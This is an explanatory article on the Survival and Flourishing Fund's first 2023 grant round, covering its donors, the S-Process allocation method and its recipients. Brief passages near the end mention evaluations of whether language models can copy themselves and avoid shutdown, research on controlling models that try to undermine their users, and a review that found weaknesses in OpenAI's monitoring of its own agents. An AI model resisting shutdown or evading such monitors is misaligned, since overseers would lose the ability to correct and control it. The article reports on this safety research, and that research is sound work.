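# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first grant round of 2023

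## The fund, the funders and the assessors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects applications from charities concerned with humanity's long-term future, recruits people to assess them and passes the results to donors. In the first half of 2023 it ran a grant round called SFF-2023-H1, with six assessors and two donors. The donors were Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit he co-founded that works on large-scale risks from technology. Most of the money went to AI safety and governance.

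Austin (2023), in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*, reported on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 April 2023 that SFF's recommendations had just come out. Austin copied a list of 29 grants. The later version on SFF's website adds a thirtieth, to the research programme Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems.

### A fund that gives advice

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It runs the application form and the assessment, and ends each round by advising donors where to send their money. In SFF's terms, a Funder is a donor whose money the round distributes. A Recommender is an assessor who evaluates applications and states, in numbers, how valuable money would be to each applicant. Each Funder decides how far to defer to each Recommender, and a procedure called the S-Process turns these judgements into grant amounts.

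The recommended amounts are not binding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) states that some of the listed grants might fall through for logistical reasons and that the Funders are free to make grants the S-Process did not endorse.

The wording is cautious partly for legal reasons. SFF has a donor-advised fund in its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor to such a fund permanently gives the money to the public charity that hosts it, and can then only advise on where it goes. Some of SFF's grants go through this fund and some through donor-advised funds elsewhere. A sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, occasionally processes others.

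The receiving charity is the legal entity that takes the money, and it is often not the organisation that applied. Many small projects have no charitable status and work under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts donations for them and is responsible for how they spend the money. The grant to Arkose, for example, went to the Players Philanthropy Fund.

SFF grew out of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an earlier channel for Tallinn's giving. Andrew Critch, a mathematician, founded BERI in 2017 to provide free services to university groups working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. BERI also made grants to charities from Tallinn's donations, and later wanted to hand that job to someone else. In 2019 it gave about $2 million, also from Tallinn, to start SFF. Critch set up the fund with Tallinn's support and helped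 devise the S-Process.

BERI then became one of SFF's grantees. By July 2022 it had received more than $1.6 million from SFF and more than $7 million from Tallinn, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. It was also the receiving charity for two grants in the 2023 round, one of which supported its collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, where Critch has worked as a research scientist.

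### Tallinn's pledge

Tallinn co-founded Skype and was one of its first engineers. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reported for Fortune that an early investment in the AI company DeepMind first made Tallinn worry that superhuman AI might destroy humanity. Tallinn told Kahn that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency and donated in that form because selling it first would have incurred tax and left less to give.

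That helps to explain an unusual pledge. In 2020 Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, announced a commitment covering the years 2020 to 2024. He fixed its size in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network:

minimum giving for a year = 20,000 × the lowest dollar price of ether in that year

Ether's lowest price in 2022 was $993.64, which made Tallinn's commitment for the year $19.9 million. *Jaan Tallinn’s 2022 Philanthropy Overview* reports $23 million in grants against it. *Jaan Tallinn’s 2023 Philanthropy Overview* gives a low of $1,190.03 and a commitment of $23.8 million. In 2024 the low was $2,100, and *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 Philanthropy Overview* puts the last of the five commitments at $42 million.

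The formula favors the donor. A one-day drop in the price of ether can lower the obligation for the whole year, while a rise increases it only if the price stays high from January to December. Nobody knows the final figure until the year is over. When SFF published its recommendations in April 2023, Tallinn could calculate the most that the pledge might require of him that year (20,000 times the lowest price so far), but a later fall in the price could still have reduced it.

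When SFF called for applications to SFF-2023-H1, it named only Tallinn as a donor, and FLI's name appears with the results. Tallinn had also been the only Funder in the previous round, although SFF had announced a second donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, alongside him for a round in late 2021. Tallinn helped to found FLI, so the two were not unconnected donors who happened to agree.

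### The six Recommenders

Three of the six let SFF publish their names. Olle Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and has written for years about the risks of AI. Steve Omohundro is a computer scientist best known for his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which argued that capable AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, whatever their goals. Daniel Kokotajlo was then a researcher on OpenAI's governance team and left the company in 2024.

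All three, then, already took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, though their views were not fixed. Häggström (2024) described changing his mind about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field who had publicly given up most hope for it. Häggström had wondered whether Yudkowsky should show more humility, but became more sympathetic to such frankness after seeing a chart that an Anthropic researcher published in June 2023, when the round was already over.

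SFF changes its assessors regularly. The previous round also had six. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists the three who agreed to be named, Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance and Scott Garrabrant, and none of them is among the named Recommenders of 2023. The 2023 panel had at least some new members and advised on about twice as much money.

The other three Recommenders of 2023 remain anonymous. SFF lets any Recommender publish their own early and final scores, provided they hide the identity of colleagues who asked for anonymity and respect applicants' privacy. It accepts that this might make the other Recommenders' scores easier to work out, and asks people not to try.

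Anonymity is obviously useful in a small field, where an assessor may have to mark down a friend's project or a future employer. But it also prevents outsiders from checking half the panel for ties to grantees. The people around SFF and its grantees overlap a good deal. Besides Critch's ties to BERI, Tallinn sat on the board of the Center for AI Safety by December 2023, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023). The Center received the smallest grant on the list, so this tie hardly looks like favouritism.

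### Applying to the round

Applications were due on 30 January 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute the money by the end of May, according to its *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*. Assessors could ignore anything that arrived late. SFF expected to give out about $10 million and pointed applicants to a statement of priorities from its largest Funder.

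This round was for charities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) opened the next round to companies "for the first time", according to its *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement*. The restriction to charities concerned legal form more than the type of work. Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform whose founders had chosen to run it for profit, still received a grant, with Manifold for Charity as the receiving charity.

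Anyone who applied by 23 January could also ask for a Speculation Grant, a faster payment that SFF makes before the round ends and then deducts from the amount the round recommends. A single Speculation Grantor, a person with a budget for these grants, can approve one. In this round, an applicant could receive up to $200,000 from each grantor who approved the request. SFF promised most decisions by 7 February and most payments by 14 March, weeks before the main results.

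Tallinn pays for these grants. The programme was new in January 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) wrote in the blog post *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn had given him $200,000 to direct to charities more or less as he liked.

A charity that receives an early payment, called a Speculation Grant, ends up with either that amount or the amount recommended later in the round, whichever is higher. If the later figure is higher, SFF recommends a further payment of the difference. Otherwise it recommends nothing more. Eleven of the thirty entries in the 2023 table include a Speculation Grant, and only the Centre for the Governance of AI received an early grant larger than its eventual recommendation.

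The grantors also have something at stake, since their say over future grants grows or shrinks depending on how their past grants are judged. A 2025 version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* gives an example. A grantor with a budget of $200,000 approves $50,000 for an institute, which leaves $150,000. When the next round closes, its Recommenders in effect judge that this $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 would have done if every dollar had been as valuable as the round's best dollar. Tallinn has chosen to pay back three dollars for each dollar of value measured in this way, so the budget grows by $99,000 to $249,000. None of this money goes to the grantor personally.

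The scheme rewards grantors for guessing early what a panel of Recommenders will like. A grantor may still back a project that the panel is likely to dislike, but will have less to give away next time. So although one person makes the first decision in the fast channel, its grants should move closer to the panels' preferences over the years.

### Twice the expected money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had estimated $10 million for the round, which came to $21 million. The totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show that its earlier estimates were much closer.

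| Round | SFF's estimate ($ million) | Total by SFF's count ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | 1–2 | 2.01 |
| 2020-H1 | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 |
| 2020-H2 | 2.5–3 | 3.625 |
| 2021-H1 | 9–10 | 9.756 |
| 2021-H2 | 8–12 | 9.609 |
| 2022-H1 | 5–10 | 8.063 |
| 2022-H2 | 8 | 10 |
| 2023-H1 | 10 | 21 |
| 2023-H2 | 9–21 | 21.29 |

The last figure includes $9.62 million in grants organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. Tallinn asked SFF to add them to its announcement. Without them, the first round of 2023 was by far the larger of the two.

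The jump came when money for this kind of charity was short. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, had been paying for similar work. The best figures on what followed come from the Long-Term Future Fund, another grant-maker in the same field. *April 2023*, by its managers Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), reports an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The managers had raised their standard at the end of 2022 because less money was available for such projects overall. Under the new standard, they would have turned down 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year.

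One of the managers, Oliver Habryka, had also helped design SFF's Speculation Grants. He wrote that a great many good projects could no longer pay people what they used to. He thought the new public attention to AI risk might bring in more money and ease the shortage, though he was very unsure.

How far any of this applies to SFF's round is a matter of inference. The Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants in sixteen months for a little over $12 million, many of them stipends for individuals, whereas SFF's thirty grants averaged close to $700,000 and went to institutions. A rush of individuals applying to the Long-Term Future Fund does not prove that charities rushed to apply to SFF. The shortage of money is the likelier link, since organisations that had counted on FTX, or on donors who were now cutting back, had good reason to apply wherever a round was open. That shortage might explain why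 SFF's applicants could use more money, but not why the Funders had more to give. On the Funders' side, the clearest difference from the previous round is the presence of FLI.

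## How the S-Process set the amounts

The S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", lets Recommenders and Funders see where the money would go under many different arrangements before anyone commits it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes the 2023 version in one paragraph. Zvi Mowshowitz and Oliver Habryka have explained the mechanics in more detail, though for other years. Mowshowitz, a writer, was a Recommender in late 2021 and in 2024. Habryka helped build the S-Process and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which won $1,733,000 in the 2023 round.

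### Drawing the curves

Every Recommender gives every application a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the organisation already has from the round. The curve normally slopes downwards, since an organisation spends its first dollars on what it needs most.

Zvi (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, recalls that Recommenders in his earlier round had three settings for each curve. They chose the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further dollars stop being useful, and the concavity, which bends the line between those two points. With no bend the curve is a straight line:

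value of the next dollar = V × (1 − m/L)

Here V is the value of the first dollar, m is what the organisation already has from the round, and L is the amount beyond which more money would do no good. If V is 10 and L is $1 million, the first dollar scores 10 and the next dollar after $500,000 scores 5.

These settings are from 2021. SFF mentioned the curves in its 2023 announcement but did not say how Recommenders drew them. In 2021, Recommenders could also rate "hold", a pretend applicant that stood for saving the money for a later round.

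### Taking turns

An algorithm then takes each Recommender in turn, repeatedly, and assigns a small sum to whichever organisation has the highest value on that Recommender's curves at that point. In 2021 and 2024 the sum was $1,000. Every amount in the 2023 table is a multiple of $1,000, which is consistent with the same sum, though SFF could also have rounded the figures.

The following example is invented and much simpler than a real round. Recommenders A and B each direct $600,000, in steps of $100,000, among organisations X, Y and Z. The small letters stand for what each organisation has received so far, in thousands of dollars.

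- A values X at 10(1 − x/1000) and Y at 4(1 − y/1000).
- B values Y at 10(1 − y/500) and Z at 6(1 − z/1000).

Any value not listed is zero, no curve falls below zero, and ties go to Y.

| Turn | A's choice (value) | B's choice (value) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X (10) | Y (10) |
| 2 | X (9) | Y (8) |
| 3 | X (8) | Y (6, tied with Z) |
| 4 | X (7) | Z (6) |
| 5 | X (6) | Z (5.4) |
| 6 | X (5) | Z (4.8) |

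X ends with $600,000, Y with $300,000 and Z with $300,000. If a committee instead divided the same $1.2 million using the average of the two curves for each organisation, the first dollar would score 5 at X, 7 at Y and 3 at Z. X would still get $600,000, but Y would get $400,000 and Z $200,000.

The difference comes from A's lukewarm opinion of Y. It has no effect when the two take turns, because A always has a better use for the next $100,000. When their scores are averaged, it raises Y's score, while A's indifference to Z halves Z's. On a panel of six, a project that one person scored at 6 and the others at zero would average 1. This is why SFF says the system generally favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, and warns that the list does not represent the panel's average opinion.

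Turn-taking also makes it pointless to inflate every score. If A doubled all of A's numbers, A's order of preference and the grants would stay the same. Under averaging, the same doubling would give X $700,000, Y $500,000 and Z nothing.

### Discussion and deference

Once the Recommenders have seen a first set of results, they meet to discuss the applications. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for any number of topics, and discuss the most popular first. Then they revise their curves, and the algorithm runs again. Their numbers become final at the end of the last meeting. In 2021 the software highlighted where Recommenders disagreed.

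Each Funder also has curves, which show how valuable it would be to let each Recommender direct the next dollar and determine how much each one directs. If the Funder in the example trusted A more and let A direct $800,000 and B $400,000, X would get $800,000, Y $300,000 and Z $100,000. In 2021, the Recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least, excluding what went to "hold".

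Habryka described the end of the process in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of the charity Manifund. The Funder decides last, using a slider to set the total and see how the list of grants changes as it rises. A Funder who thinks the Recommenders reasoned badly can give less, or nothing. If the 2023 round worked this way, Tallinn and FLI could have seen what more money would fund before they settled the total, which would help explain why it came to twice SFF's estimate.

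In 2023 the Funders could also make final adjustments to the amounts. SFF publishes one figure for each grant and no breakdown by Recommender, so outsiders cannot tell which of the algorithm's figures a Funder changed.

### Disagreeing in public

A Recommender cannot block a grant that a colleague wants to make, but can publicly disendorse it. SFF marks the grant with one asterisk for each Recommender who does so. No grant in SFF-2023-H1 received an asterisk.

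The clean list shows only that no one objected strongly enough to insist on the mark. A Recommender might think a grant useless, or even mildly harmful, and still not want to publicly criticise a small organisation in the same field.

The asterisk is milder than an earlier rule. At the start of the late 2021 round, a single Recommender could keep a grant off the public list, though the charity would still get the money. The Recommenders unanimously gave up this right during the round, some of them fearing that people would take an unused veto as approval. Zvi would have used his against a grant to the AI Objectives Institute, whose agenda he thought harmful. In 2023 a panel without him gave the institute $492,000, and nobody disendorsed the grant.

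### The case for the lone enthusiast

The design suits projects that most assessors would find odd or hard to judge. Zvi argues that many of the best uses of charitable money, such as abstract mathematics, have a small chance of a very large payoff. A committee that needs broad agreement tends to pass over such work, but under the S-Process, one person who understands the work can fund it without persuading the other five.

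The S-Process also lets Recommenders judge somewhat independently. Each one produces a full set of numbers and keeps control of them after the discussion, so they don't have to agree on a common score. Their judgements aren't fully independent, though, because they talk for hours and often start with the same impressions of well-known groups.

The same feature lets one mistaken enthusiast fund something that the rest of the panel considers dangerous. Zvi complained after 2021 that the algorithm hardly distinguished between a colleague who thought a project was mediocre and one who thought it would do serious damage, because neither would give it money. He suggested letting Recommenders enter negative numbers that everyone could see, and funding widely supported projects before the turns began.

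SFF in effect answers that it wants strong individual support to count for more than consensus. The asterisk records an objection but gives the objector no control over anyone else's share. Zvi himself admitted that the mathematical fixes he had thought of would create bad incentives. In 2021, Recommenders dropped several projects after colleagues persuaded them that the projects were harmful.

### Reasons to shade the numbers

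A Recommender gains nothing by doubling every score, but can game turn-taking in other ways, such as by hiding an interest in a popular organisation and leaving the others to fund it.

Suppose A valued Y exactly as B does. If both entered honest numbers, X would get $500,000, Y $300,000 and Z $400,000. If B entered zero for Y, A would have to support Y alone, and X would get $400,000, Y $200,000 and Z $600,000. Each one's total is the sum of their true scores for every $100,000 step. Hiding B's interest in Y raises B's total slightly, from 44.4 to 45, but lowers A's much more, from 64 to 52.

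Habryka told Chen that this is one reason for the Funder to move last. The Funder can look for Recommenders who are holding back and send less money through them. Zvi thought his colleagues in 2021 had entered their views honestly, and a Recommender who wants to be invited back has some reason to do so. Neither point rules out that some Recommenders adjusted their numbers strategically in 2023, and the published totals would not show it.

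Under the three settings of 2021, a simpler way for an applicant to gain was to convince assessors that it could use a lot of money. In the original example, suppose Y persuades B that it could use $1 million instead of $500,000. B still scores Y's first dollar at 10, but B's curve for Y now falls half as fast. Y's grant rises from $300,000 to $500,000, and Z's falls to $100,000.

Zvi published advice to this effect after his first round and saw the result in 2024, when many applicants asked for far more than they had ever spent. He went through the applications again to try to correct for this by rewarding modest requests, and at least one Recommender held large requests against the applicants. If the 2023 Recommenders used the older settings, that round's large grants may partly reflect how much money each organisation said it could use.

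### Little time and familiar names

The Recommenders have other jobs and many organisations to judge. In 2024 they had well over 100 charities to consider and three or four three-hour meetings. Twelve hours divided equally among 100 charities would give each charity about seven minutes. Zvi, one of the Recommenders, read most applications once and quickly decided they had little chance. A promising one might get a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes. His decisions alone directed roughly $1 million.

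After 2021 he proposed paying assistants to investigate every applicant before the Recommenders started. Habryka would rather Recommenders specialise. He told Chen it was "insane" for the Survival and Flourishing Fund to want every Recommender to read every application, when someone who knows nothing about biological defence could leave applications on that subject to others. By 2026 the fund required Recommenders only to skim each application that had an approved Speculation Grant, a lighter duty than Habryka describes. It says their time is limited and it does not expect them to evaluate every application fully, which confirms that some get only a skim.

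When assessors are short of time, people they already know benefit. In 2024 Zvi felt most confident when someone he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it, or when he could check an impressive achievement himself. He said this gave insiders an advantage. He tried to correct for it, but he doubted that he had done enough and did not know how to fix the problem within this kind of structure.

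The S-Process has some safeguards. In 2021 Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest and the panel voted on them. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about that organisation but could not join the discussion of it or fund it. Zvi had to recuse himself from Lightcone for this reason, and believed this had cost Lightcone a good deal of money. Tallinn also chose that panel partly at random, from a list meant to include different outlooks and some newcomers. These measures limit favours to close friends, but they do less for capable applicants whom no one on the panel has heard of or has time to call.

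### Grants without reasons

The 2023 table lists each grant's amount, recipient and purpose, which is always general support. It gives no reasons for the amounts, such as the $2,028,000 for FAR AI, a research group, or the $22,000 for the Center for AI Safety. A very small sum could mean that one Recommender's last few turns went to that organisation, or that the organisation had plenty of money from other sources.

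SFF leaves any explanation to the Recommenders. They are free to publish their own scores, but they are short of time and may not want to argue publicly with a charity.

A case from 2021 suggests what is lost when SFF does not publish its panel's reasoning. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) works on ways to feed people after a nuclear war or similar catastrophe. A critic had told ALLFED that its estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war was too high because it gave too little weight to the years that had passed without one, but ALLFED had not changed the figure. When Zvi wrote about the dispute, ALLFED first defended the calculation in public, then lowered the estimate after several hours of discussion with him. It still considered its work highly cost-effective. ALLFED received $1,159,000 in 2023, but neither the charity nor its other donors can tell from SFF's table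 what that year's panel thought of the revised figures.

### Changes since 2023

The next round, in the second half of 2023, followed the same steps, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund described them in nearly the same words. The larger changes began in 2024.

Recommenders could now build a curve from several straight segments, which let them put a very high value on an organisation's first $100,000 and almost none on anything more. This addressed the advantage of large requests. Zvi suspects that asking for more still helps on average, but less than it used to.

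SFF also added an artificial Recommender based on the average of everyone's curves. It takes turns with the others, so a modest share of the money now follows the panel's general opinion. In 2025 it accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). SFF weights the average so that each Recommender has equal influence, so no one should gain by doubling all their scores.

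The 2025 table shows how differently the two methods can treat an organisation. FAR AI received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group, received $1,607,000, nearly all of it from three Recommenders and none from the average. Once the three had given it so much, its next dollar may have scored too low to be chosen on any of the average's turns, so the zero does not mean that the panel disliked the institute.

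Those three belonged to the Freedom Track, one of two small panels that have worked alongside the main one since 2024. The Freedom Track looks at the risk that AI will concentrate authority, and the Fairness Track looks at using AI to help people with little power. The tracks bring in other points of view, but at first they made the shortage of time worse. Zvi sat on the Freedom Track in 2024 and could compare notes with only two people. By 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that Recommenders often crossed between tracks. The Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million instead of the expected $2–4 million, mostly for applications that were not solely about freedom.

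In 2025, Ovelle Bio also received two or more public disendorsements, and Zig Zag Technology received one. The asterisk was thus used in practice, but both organizations still received grants, including $667,000 for Ovelle Bio.

Matching pledges began in the same year. An organisation can agree to receive part of its grant only if other donors also give. For each dollar they give, SFF pays between 25 cents and four dollars, at a rate the organisation chooses. The algorithm increases the scores of organisations that agree, to account for the extra money they would have to raise. SFF hopes matching will make charities less dependent on its rounds. Matching does little for unknown applicants, who may find it hardest to attract other donors.

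Since 2024, an application has also needed a Speculation Grant to be sure of a place in the round. A Recommender can still bring in an application without one, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says this is rare. Zvi found that the requirement greatly improved the average quality of the applications Recommenders read. It saves them time, but it gives more power to the people who approve Speculation Grants. A weakness of the requirement showed in 2026, when SFF stopped Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations. Habryka told Chen that this held up money for about 25 groups, many of which had been counting on it.

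The themed rounds of 2026 come closest to the specialisation that Habryka wants. Climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement each have their own expert Recommenders, who read only the applications for their theme. SFF intends these rounds for work that earlier rounds may have passed over, so they could also help some outsiders. In the main round, Recommenders still have to skim every application that has a Speculation Grant.

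By then, Habryka was planning a separate platform with quarterly rounds, where donors could read Recommenders' comments on each application before deciding how much to give. SFF now shows how much each track contributed to a grant, but its 2025 table still includes no reasons.

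## Who received the money

The published table gives no total, but the recommended amounts in its 30 rows add up to $20,541,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also keeps a running list of recommendations from its rounds, where the rows for SFF-2023-H1 add up to $20,081,000. The $460,000 difference is the recommendation for Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), which was also missing from the list that Austin copied in April. SFF probably built the running list from that early version and never added the row.

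The planned payout, about $20.74 million, was slightly higher than the table's total because one charity had already received more than the round recommended for it. Both figures round to the $21 million that SFF reports.

SFF describes the $21 million as "distributed" in its overview of its rounds, but these figures are recommendations, and some grants might have fallen through. SFF also says the table includes only "most" of the final recommendations, so the true total could be lower or higher.

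### What the early grants changed

The eleven Speculation Grants total $2,170,000. SFF normally deducted these grants from the amounts recommended in the round. The round recommended $2,028,000 for FAR AI, which had already been awarded $170,000, so SFF had $1,858,000 left to pay. A second recommendation of $1,063,000 followed an early grant of $380,000, leaving $683,000.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) kept its early grant of $315,000 although the round recommended $116,000, which adds $199,000 to the total. The Topos Institute, a mathematics research group, had an early grant of $69,000, the amount the round later recommended. After all these deductions, about $18.57 million remained to be paid.

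Several people sometimes backed the same applicant with early grants before the panel had finished. The Church Lab Meiosis Team's $401,000, for example, must have come from at least three Speculation Grantors if SFF kept to its limit of $200,000 from each.

### The largest recipients

Seven organisations account for 63% of the recommended money. The median grant was $420,000.

| Recipient | Recommended | Share of total |
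|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center (Evals team) | $3,247,000 | 15.8% |
| FAR AI (two grants) | $3,091,000 | 15.0% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,733,000 | 8.4% |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,327,000 | 6.5% |
| Manifold Markets | $1,241,000 | 6.0% |
| ALLFED | $1,159,000 | 5.6% |
| Redwood Research | $1,098,000 | 5.3% |

The Alignment Research Center is a Berkeley non-profit that mostly does theoretical work on making AI systems behave as intended. Its Evals team, led by Beth Barnes, tested whether new language models could acquire money, copy themselves to other computers and avoid being shut down. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team early access to GPT-4 and Claude for the tests. According to METR's *Research* page, the team published an update on this work on 17 March 2023, about six weeks before SFF's recommendations came out.

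FAR AI does its own safety research and supports other researchers. Its staff helped show that simple but unusual tactics could beat Go programs that normally play far better than any human, a sign that very capable systems can have serious weaknesses. The larger of its two grants was for the organisation as a whole, and the other was for FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety.

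Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a website where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. In 2023 it was also turning an old hotel in Berkeley into a venue for conferences and visiting researchers. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in London, studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a very large scale, for example through conflicts between AI systems.

Manifold Markets let people write their own questions, many of them about AI, and bet play money on the answers. ALLFED continued its research on feeding people after a catastrophe. Redwood Research, a Berkeley group, shifted during 2023 from studying what happens inside neural networks to "AI control", or ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to undermine the people using it.

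SFF recommended much more for some of these groups than it had in the previous round. In that round, it had recommended $524,000 for FAR AI, about a sixth of what FAR AI got in 2023, and $427,000 for ALLFED. The Alignment Research Center had received $2,179,000 for the whole organisation, and in 2023 its Evals team alone got one and a half times that amount.

### Governance and smaller AI grants

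Work on AI governance received much less than technical research. The largest governance grant was $522,000 for a collaboration between BERI and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, where researchers were writing risk-management standards for general-purpose AI. The fund recommended $291,000 for the AI Governance Project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a large Washington think tank. GovAI, which does policy research and trains people for careers in the field, began at the University of Oxford.

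The Collective Intelligence Project received $300,000. It looks for ways to give the public a say in how companies build AI. In 2023 it worked with Anthropic on an experiment in which about a thousand Americans helped draft rules for a chatbot. Holtman Systems Research, which received $269,000, helped write technical standards for Europe's AI law.

Arkose got $683,000 to interest machine-learning researchers in safety. Ought, the maker of the AI research assistant Elicit, got $358,000. The University of Louisville got $274,000 for the group of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone will be able to control superintelligent AI.

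### Grants outside AI

The Church Lab Meiosis Team got $700,000, the largest grant outside AI after those to Manifold Markets and ALLFED. The team, part of Harvard geneticist George Church's laboratory, was trying to reproduce meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, in human cells outside the body. If this works, people who cannot produce eggs might one day have genetic children.

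The Unjournal received $565,000. It pays experts to review research in public, without waiting for a journal to accept it. It focuses on economics and other social science that might affect policy. The Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules as a way to reduce poverty, received $315,000.

The remaining grants went to a varied group of organizations. The Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies received $379,000, and the Centre for Long-Term Policy, a Norwegian think tank, received $325,000. Project Solve received $196,000, and fp21, which wants American foreign policy to make better use of evidence, received $172,000. Support from one enthusiastic Recommender may have been enough to secure any of these grants.

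### How much went to AI

SFF did not sort the 2023 grants by subject, so any figure for AI depends on how the recipients are classified. In the following count, each recipient belongs to only one group.

| Group | Recipients | Recommended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research and testing | Evals team, FAR AI, Center on Long-Term Risk, Redwood Research, BERI-CHAI, PIBBSS, Ought, University of Louisville, Center for AI Safety | $10,508,000 | 51% |
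| Governance, standards and public input | BERI-CLTC, AI Objectives Institute, Collective Intelligence Project, CSIS, Holtman Systems Research, GovAI | $1,990,000 | 10% |
| Recruiting researchers | Arkose | $683,000 | 3% |
| Partly about AI | Lightcone Infrastructure, University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory, Topos Institute | $2,182,000 | 11% |
| Other work | Manifold Markets, ALLFED, Church Lab, The Unjournal, Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies, Centre for Long-Term Policy, Charter Cities Institute, Project Solve, fp21, Basis Research Institute | $5,178,000 | 25% |

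Counted narrowly, the first three groups received about $13.2 million, or 64%. Including the organisations that worked partly on AI raises the total to about $15.4 million, or 75%.

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, accounts for most of the gap. LessWrong has shaped the field of AI safety more than many research groups have, but people also use it to discuss statistics, medicine and how to think clearly. The Chicago laboratory, which received $380,000, studies nuclear war and climate change as well as AI. Whether to count Basis is also debatable, since it does AI research but is not primarily a safety organisation. Its $126,000 would change the share by less than one percentage point.

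The wider count is probably a fairer description of what the round paid for, because Lightcone's websites and buildings largely served people who worried about AI. The narrow count is better for measuring how much money went directly into making AI safer.

SFF has since moved further towards AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a count on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AI at about $29 million of the $34.33 million in the 2025 round, or roughly 84%. Part of the increase could come from sorting the grants differently.

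### The Evals team becomes METR

The largest grant went to the Evals team at the Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave the center. On 4 December it became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent non-profit.

Between the two dates the team described "responsible scaling policies", under which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. METR says that many AI developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. Barnes also shared the team's first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The agents the team tested could do only the easiest tasks.

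Three years later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the skills AI would need to do AI research are advancing fast and becoming harder to measure. Barnes contributed to the paper.

METR now also studies whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes and whether anyone would notice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Why donate?* describes as a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside these companies. In October 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported that they had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several.

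Such work depends on what companies allow. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the assessors extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers could see METR's main conclusions about risk but little of what they were based on.

METR relies on donors because it refuses money from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. SFF soon became a minor donor. It recommended $204,000 for METR in 2024. That year, the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED, helped raise about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly 22 times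 SFF's 2023 grant.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without that grant. The grant came at a useful time, a few months before the team became independent and while donors were still adjusting to the collapse of FTX. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already let the team test their models, and a group with that reputation might well have found the money elsewhere. The grant was also for general support, so nobody can match its dollars to a particular report or policy.

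### The other recipients since 2023

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has continued to support most of the largest recipients, though often with much smaller sums. The table below gives later recommendations in thousands of dollars, including matching pledges.

| Recipient | 2023-H1 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evals team, now METR | 3,247 | 548 | 2,201 |
| FAR AI | 3,091 | 919 | 875 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1,733 | 1,311 | 3,682 |
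| Center on Long-Term Risk | 1,327 | 200 | 362 |
| Manifold Markets | 1,241 | none | none |
| ALLFED | 1,159 | 30 | 673 |
| Redwood Research | 1,098 | none | none |
| PIBBSS | 460 | 1,014 | 564 |
| GovAI | 116 | 756 | 826 |

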